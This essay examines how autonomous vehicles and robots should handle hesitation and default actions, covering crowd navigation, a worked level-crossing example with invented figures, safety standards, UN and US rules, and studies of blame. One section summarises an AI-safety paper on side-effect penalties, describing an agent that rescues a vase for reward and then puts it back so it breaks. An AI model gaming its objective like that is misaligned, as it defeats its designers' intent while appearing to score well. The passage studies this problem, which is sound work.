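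Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2015) later tested the idea in 488 runs with a real robot in dense crowds. At densities approaching 0.8 people per square metre, a version of the cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. The more cautious assumption therefore also made the robot less safe, perhaps because people find it hard to walk around a robot that stops and swerves without warning.

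At a junction with dead traffic lights, drivers edge forward and let one another in. A car that waits until it is certain of a gap may wait a very long time. Two such cars facing each other can both wait for the other to go, which might be part of why Waymo's robotaxis blocked one another in San Francisco, though the company has not said so.

Relying on people to cooperate is much riskier at high speed. Someone who walks into a slow robot may get a bruise, but a pedestrian who hasn't noticed a car travelling at 70 km/h won't step aside for it. The system can also mispredict what people will do. Waymo's school-bus fault began with new predictions of what others intended, which made the cars too likely to move.

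### Why "do nothing" is a poor baseline

AI safety researchers face a more abstract version of the same problem. They want an agent to do its task without causing unnecessary damage, but they can't list every kind of damage in advance. One proposal is to penalise the agent for changes it causes relative to a baseline, and an obvious baseline is what would have happened if it had done nothing.

In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed a penalty that measures how many situations have become harder to reach than they would have been under a baseline. An agent that breaks a vase can never return to a world with an intact vase, so it is penalized. In the stepwise version, the baseline at each moment is what would happen if the agent did nothing instead of taking its next action.

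The paper gives the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent does nothing at any point, the car leaves the road and crashes. Almost anything else it does looks harmless compared with a crash, so the penalty meant to discourage careless behaviour would not apply if the agent spilled coffee in the car.

If a moving car's software does nothing, the car keeps its speed and steering rather than stopping. Stopping is a manoeuvre that takes time and space, and it can leave the car in a safe place or a dangerous one. A car that is already stationary will stay stopped if its software does nothing, but the harm may keep growing, as it did in San Francisco.

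Measuring from the starting point would give the agent a reason to prevent any change, including changes that other people make. Comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted can lead it to undo its own good work. In one of the paper's examples, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks, as it would have if the agent had never acted.

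Krakovna and colleagues suggest that following the road would be a better baseline for the driving agent, but point out that such a baseline is hard to define without knowing the task. Car designers do know the task, and the UN rule for lane-keeping systems already contains a default of this kind, under which the car normally follows its lane for a while after an unanswered takeover request.

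## How designers set and test the rule

Designers who know a machine's task can work out in advance how long the machine may wait and what it should do when the wait ends. Consider a grocery delivery robot that travels along the pavement and has to cross a two-track railway. All the figures in this example are invented.

### A delivery robot on a level crossing

The robot is halfway across a strip 12 metres wide where a train could hit it. It stops because its camera shows a dark band ahead that could be either a shadow or a gap that would trap a wheel. At that moment the warning lights start to flash, and a train will arrive in 25 seconds. The robot can drive forwards at 1 metre per second, reverse at 0.5 metres per second, stay where it is, or ask a remote worker what the band is.

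The team first works out the last moment at which each action still helps. The robot needs 6 seconds to get clear forwards and 12 backwards. With a 3-second margin, it has to set off forwards within 16 seconds of the first flash or backwards within 10. At the first flash it is already too late to stop the train, which at 120 km/h is 833 metres away and needs 926 metres to brake at 0.6 m/s². A warning would have had to reach the driver about 3 seconds before the lights came on. A robot that gets stuck on a crossing should therefore call the railway immediately, even if no train seems to be coming.

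The team then measures how long checks and answers take, including the slow ones. The robot's second look at the band takes 1 second and leaves a 10% chance that the band is a gap. In unannounced drills, remote workers answer half of these requests within 7 seconds, 70% within 9, 85% within 12 and 99% within 24. If the robot asks 1 second after the first flash, it can wait 9 seconds before it has to reverse, so 30% of answers would come too late.

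The designers then assign a loss to each harm: 1,000 units for a collision and zero for late groceries. Driving forwards at once has a 10% chance of trapping the robot, so its expected loss is 100. Reversing has a 2% chance of failing, because a wheel can catch on a rail, so its expected loss is 20. Doing nothing, or setting off after the margin has run out, has an expected loss of 1,000.

Asking the workers could reduce the expected loss below 20, because their answer can change what the robot does. Suppose they are right 95% of the time, and the robot goes forwards if they answer "shadow" and reverses if they answer "gap". A timely answer then reduces the expected loss to 7.8, of which 5 comes from gaps that workers mistake for shadows and 2.8 from reversing.

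The default action matters more than anything else the team chooses. Asking has an expected loss of 11.5 if the robot reverses after 9 seconds without an answer, and about 305 if it stays where it is.

While it waits, the robot may also back up 1.5 metres, as far as the nearest rail but not over it. Backing up moves the last moment for reversing from 10 seconds to 13, and the last moment for going forwards from 16 to 14.5. The worker has 12 seconds to answer instead of 9, and the expected loss falls to 9.6. The team would not let the robot creep forwards for a better view, because every metre forwards adds 2 seconds to the time it needs to reverse out.

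The team can now test how the rule performs when people are slow, wrong or absent. The table gives the expected losses under the 12-second limit.

| Test | Robot reverses by default | Robot stays still by default |
|---|---|---|
| Workers perform as in the drills | 9.6 | 157 |
| Half the answers come too late | 13.9 | 504 |
| One answer in five is wrong | 24.4 | 171 |
| Nobody answers | 20 | 1,000 |

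If the robot reverses by default when no one answers, an absent worker makes the outcome no worse than if the robot had reversed at once, but a careless worker makes it worse. If more than about 15% of answers are wrong, the robot should reverse without asking, so the team has to test the workers' accuracy as carefully as their speed.

Reversing after a wait may be riskier than assumed, because the wait leaves no time for a second attempt. If the wait doubled the chance of failure to 4%, asking would have an expected loss of 15, which is still lower than 20. Changing the figure of 1,000 for a collision would not change the order of the losses in the table, because they all come from collisions and would change in proportion.

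Many robots may also request help at once, such as after a snowfall, when dark bands appear on every path in the city. If the company has three workers who spend 10 seconds on each request, and nine other robots are ahead in the queue, no worker will look at the crossing until about 30 seconds after the request, when the train has already passed. The default still gets the robot off the tracks. If requests from crossings go to the front of the queue, a worker comes free after about 3 seconds, which leaves 9 seconds for the answer and brings the expected loss back to 11.5.

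The most useful improvement is for the robot to examine the whole path from the edge of the railway crossing and ask about anything unclear there, where waiting only delays the groceries. Its default when unsure should also change at the edge, from stopping to getting clear of the tracks. Stopping is a good rule on the pavement, but on the rails it could leave the robot in the path of a train.

### What the safety standards require

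Three engineering standards cover parts of this procedure. ISO 26262 deals with faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. It defines a fault-tolerant time interval, which runs from when a fault occurs to when it could lead to a dangerous event if no safety mechanism acted. The system must detect the fault and react to it within that interval. A pavement robot is probably outside the standard's scope, but its designers can borrow the method. If the main computer fails in the middle of the crossing just as the lights come on, the interval is 25 seconds. Driving clear takes 6 seconds, so with the same 3-second margin, a backup computer has 16 seconds to detect the failure and take over.

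This works like a time budget, except that the time is counted from a fault. Uber's log from the Tempe crash contained no faults, so there was no point to count from.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though every component works as designed. A sensor may be too weak for the conditions, the software may predict movement badly, or people may misuse the system in a foreseeable way. Designers sort scenarios by whether they are dangerous and whether they are already known. They reduce the risk in the known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones. A pause that lasts too long falls under the standard, whose term for such a weakness is "functional insufficiency". *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that NHTSA used the same phrase in its July 2026 letter about robotaxis that obstruct emergency crews.

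UL 4600 is a standard for autonomous products that work without a human driver. It requires a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a "structured, evidence-based argument" that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. For the robot, the main claim might be that it will not be on a crossing when a train arrives. Claims about the deadlines, the workers' response times and the default would support it, each with its own evidence. A reviewer can look for the weakest part, and might find that the company ran all its drills in the daytime. The company also has to keep measuring after launch. If the share of late answers rises from 15% to 40%, the company needs to revise the argument.

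None of these standards sets a maximum time for hesitation. They usefully require the designer to choose a limit and defend it, but most of the evidence comes from a company that wants to sell the product. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment, though the assessor still depends heavily on the company's data.

### The UN rules and the American plans

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted global rules for automated driving that also rely on a safety case instead of a single measure of performance. The rules have two versions with the same content, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Countries that apply the UN Regulation accept one another's approvals. The United States, China and Canada voted for the Global Technical Regulation, which has no such arrangement, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

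Manufacturers will have to submit to audits of how they manage safety, show that their tests are credible, record safety data and keep monitoring their vehicles on the road. An official of the UN group behind the rules told AFP that he expected them to enter into force in January 2027. On 15 October, governments and manufacturers held a first workshop on applying the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The grocery robot will probably have to wait longer, since UN experts concluded that delivery robots may need their own vehicle category.

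The draft regulation that a UN working party approved in January required an automated system to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Designers can judge hesitation against that standard, but they still have to work out how quickly such a driver would respond.

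NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, plans to list "behavioral competencies" for driverless vehicles and develop objective, repeatable tests for each. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. He hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

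The work is at an early stage. The Office of Management and Budget listed October 2026 for a first notice asking for public comment, but NHTSA does not appear to have published one by early December. The agency is funding a three-year, $5 million research consortium to help develop the standards. Its voluntary guidance, last revised in 2017, will cover remote assistance and behaviour after a crash, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

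A manufacturer can tune its software to a test scene it knows in advance, and a reviewer can accept a persuasive safety case that turns out to be wrong. A fixed test of deferral would be cheap and informative. An inspector could cut the connection to the remote worker while the car is waiting for an answer, then see where the car ends up and how long it takes to get there.

A bill in Congress would also set a time limit for people. Introduced by Representative Kevin Mullin, it would require driverless-car companies to run an emergency hotline that responds within 30 seconds, Fischer reports. That would help a fire crew blocked by a parked robotaxi, but the warning at the robot's crossing lasts less than 30 seconds.

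### What became of the NTSB's recommendations

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB made six recommendations. The table gives their wording from the NTSB's letters (NTSB, 2019) and their status from its *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* (updated April 2026) and *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

| Recipient | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require companies that test on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment | Open, unacceptable response |
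| NHTSA | Evaluate those reports, including how companies monitor their operators | Open, unacceptable response |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for crashes and inattentive operators | Open, awaiting response |
| Arizona | Have experts review applications before granting a permit | Open, awaiting response |
| Association of state motor vehicle agencies | Tell all states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the Arizona measures | Closed December 2020 |
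| Uber's Advanced Technologies Group | Finish setting up its safety management system | Closed April 2024 |

By the time the NTSB closed the last of these, another developer had bought Uber's self-driving unit.

NHTSA (2020) declined to make the reports compulsory because developers did not agree on how to judge such information, and because it considered voluntary disclosure the "best and quickest way" to achieve transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider once there was more agreement. The lack of agreed measures was a real problem, but it was a stronger reason not to grade the reports than not to collect them. With compulsory reports in 2018, NHTSA could have asked Uber what its car did during the second after it detected an emergency. The NTSB still finds that many of the voluntary reports contain little useful technical information, and that no federal rule requires companies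 to manage the risks of testing on public roads.

The US transport department has since taken a partial step by asking Congress in July 2026 to make safety management systems mandatory, according to Fischer. None of the six recommendations dealt directly with delayed braking, so even if all of them had been followed, each developer and whoever reviewed its plan would still have decided whether to delay braking.

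### How late is too late?

Comparing a machine with a careful driver requires choosing when to start timing the driver. In the Tempe crash, an attentive driver would have had 3.5 seconds to brake if timed from the first radar detection, but only 1.9 seconds if timed from the end of the curve, when Herzberg stepped into the next lane.

In 2022, Johan Engström and colleagues at Waymo proposed a model, summarised in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), that measures a driver's response time from the moment the driver first sees something unexpected. In the model, the driver responds once enough surprising evidence has built up.

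Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driver responds when surprise reaches 3 units and then needs half a second to move a foot to the brake. A child who runs into the road adds 15 units a second, so the driver brakes after 0.7 seconds. A parked car that slowly pulls out adds 2 units a second, so the driver brakes after 2 seconds. Holding a machine to a fixed reaction time of 1.5 seconds would be too lenient in the first case and too strict in the second.

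Engström and colleagues fitted a simple version of the model to drivers' responses in real crashes and near-crashes, recorded in a large American study of everyday driving. These data are better evidence than a simulator study, but they exclude drivers who responded early enough to avoid even a near-crash. The fitted model may therefore describe people who are slower than a careful driver, which would make the test easier for the machine to pass. The fit also depends on people judging from a recording when an event became surprising.

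Waymo used the model to simulate a driver who is sober and never looks away from the road. In 2022 it reported that this driver would have avoided 10 of 16 reconstructed fatal crashes in Arizona (62.5%), and that Waymo's own software would have avoided 12 (75%).

Critics can fairly object that a company should not set the benchmark for its own product. At 54 km/h, starting the timing half a second later lets the vehicle travel another 7.5 metres before its response counts as late. Waymo can reply that it published its method and chose a driver who is never distracted, a higher standard than the average motorist. Publication lets others find mistakes, but Waymo still chose the crashes, the model and the points at which timing starts. A regulator could set the driver model itself, as the UN did for lane-keeping systems. It could also have outsiders mark when each hazard became surprising, before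 they learn how the software performed.

### Blame and the temptation to do nothing

A company's expectations about what will happen after a crash also influence the rule it sets, even when it has a good benchmark. Awad et al. (2020) ran five experiments on whom people blame when a car kills a pedestrian. Participants read about a hypothetical crash. In the most relevant versions, a human and a machine shared control, one as the main driver and the other as a backup meant to correct mistakes.

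In a missed intervention, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the backup does nothing, so both make a mistake. In a bad intervention, the main driver is on a safe course and the backup swerves into the pedestrian, so only the backup makes a mistake. Participants rated each one's blame on a scale from 0 to 100 and, in the first three studies, also rated how much each had caused the death.

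After a bad intervention, the backup scored around 60 points higher than the main driver in the first two studies, with no reliable difference between human and machine backups. After a missed intervention, people blamed the human more than the machine in all five studies.

| Study | Participants compared | Extra points for the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short descriptions | 786 | 16.9 |
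| 2. Short descriptions | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. A choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Newspaper articles, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The difference is consistent in direction but varies in size, and it is very small in the most representative sample. People who hear about a real crash also learn more than these participants did, and news coverage or an investigator's findings may influence them.

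The experiments suggest that the way people assign blame could reward a poor design. In the second study, a machine that failed to swerve received a blame score of 75.6 when it drove alone and 59.5 when it had a human backup who also failed. A manufacturer can therefore reduce its share of the blame by adding a human backup, even if that person has no time to act.

People may also blame a backup machine less for failing to intervene than for intervening wrongly. Awad and colleagues' statistical model implies average blame scores of about 50 for a missed intervention and 80 for a bad one in the first two studies. If a company weighs errors by blame as well as harm, and either error would kill someone, the probability at which its machine should act rises from 50% to about 61%. The effect is smaller for emergency braking because a false stop usually does little harm. The 2.3% threshold calculated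 earlier from the Honda complaints would rise to about 3.7%.

Comfort targets can have the same effect, because false alarms show up sooner than misses. Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 km a day and its engineers cut needless hard stops from one per 1,000 km to one per 2,000 km. They will see about 50 fewer stops the next day. If the change also causes one more missed pedestrian every 10 million km, the first will occur after 100 days on average. Until then, weekly reviews of passenger comfort could make the change look like a success.

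Other evidence suggests that makers have less reason to favor inaction. A missed intervention draws less blame than a bad one when a human shares the blame, but a driverless car has no human driver. Its blame score of 75.6 for doing nothing is close to the 80 for a bad intervention, so its maker has much less to gain from inaction. Regulators also punish misses more readily than false alarms. Most of Waymo's recalls concerned cars that failed to stop or keep their distance, and the US braking standard tests much more rigorously for missed braking than for false braking. Honda also won the lawsuit over its cars' unnecessary braking.

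Awad and colleagues expected juries to be too lenient on manufacturers when the driver had also made a mistake, and suggested that federal rules might have to correct for this. A federal jury's verdict in Miami in August 2025 only partly fit that expectation. A Tesla driver using Autopilot had looked away to find a dropped phone, and neither he nor the car braked before it killed a woman beside the road. The jury assigned more of the responsibility to the driver (two-thirds) than to Tesla (one-third), as the experiments would predict, but it still ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment.
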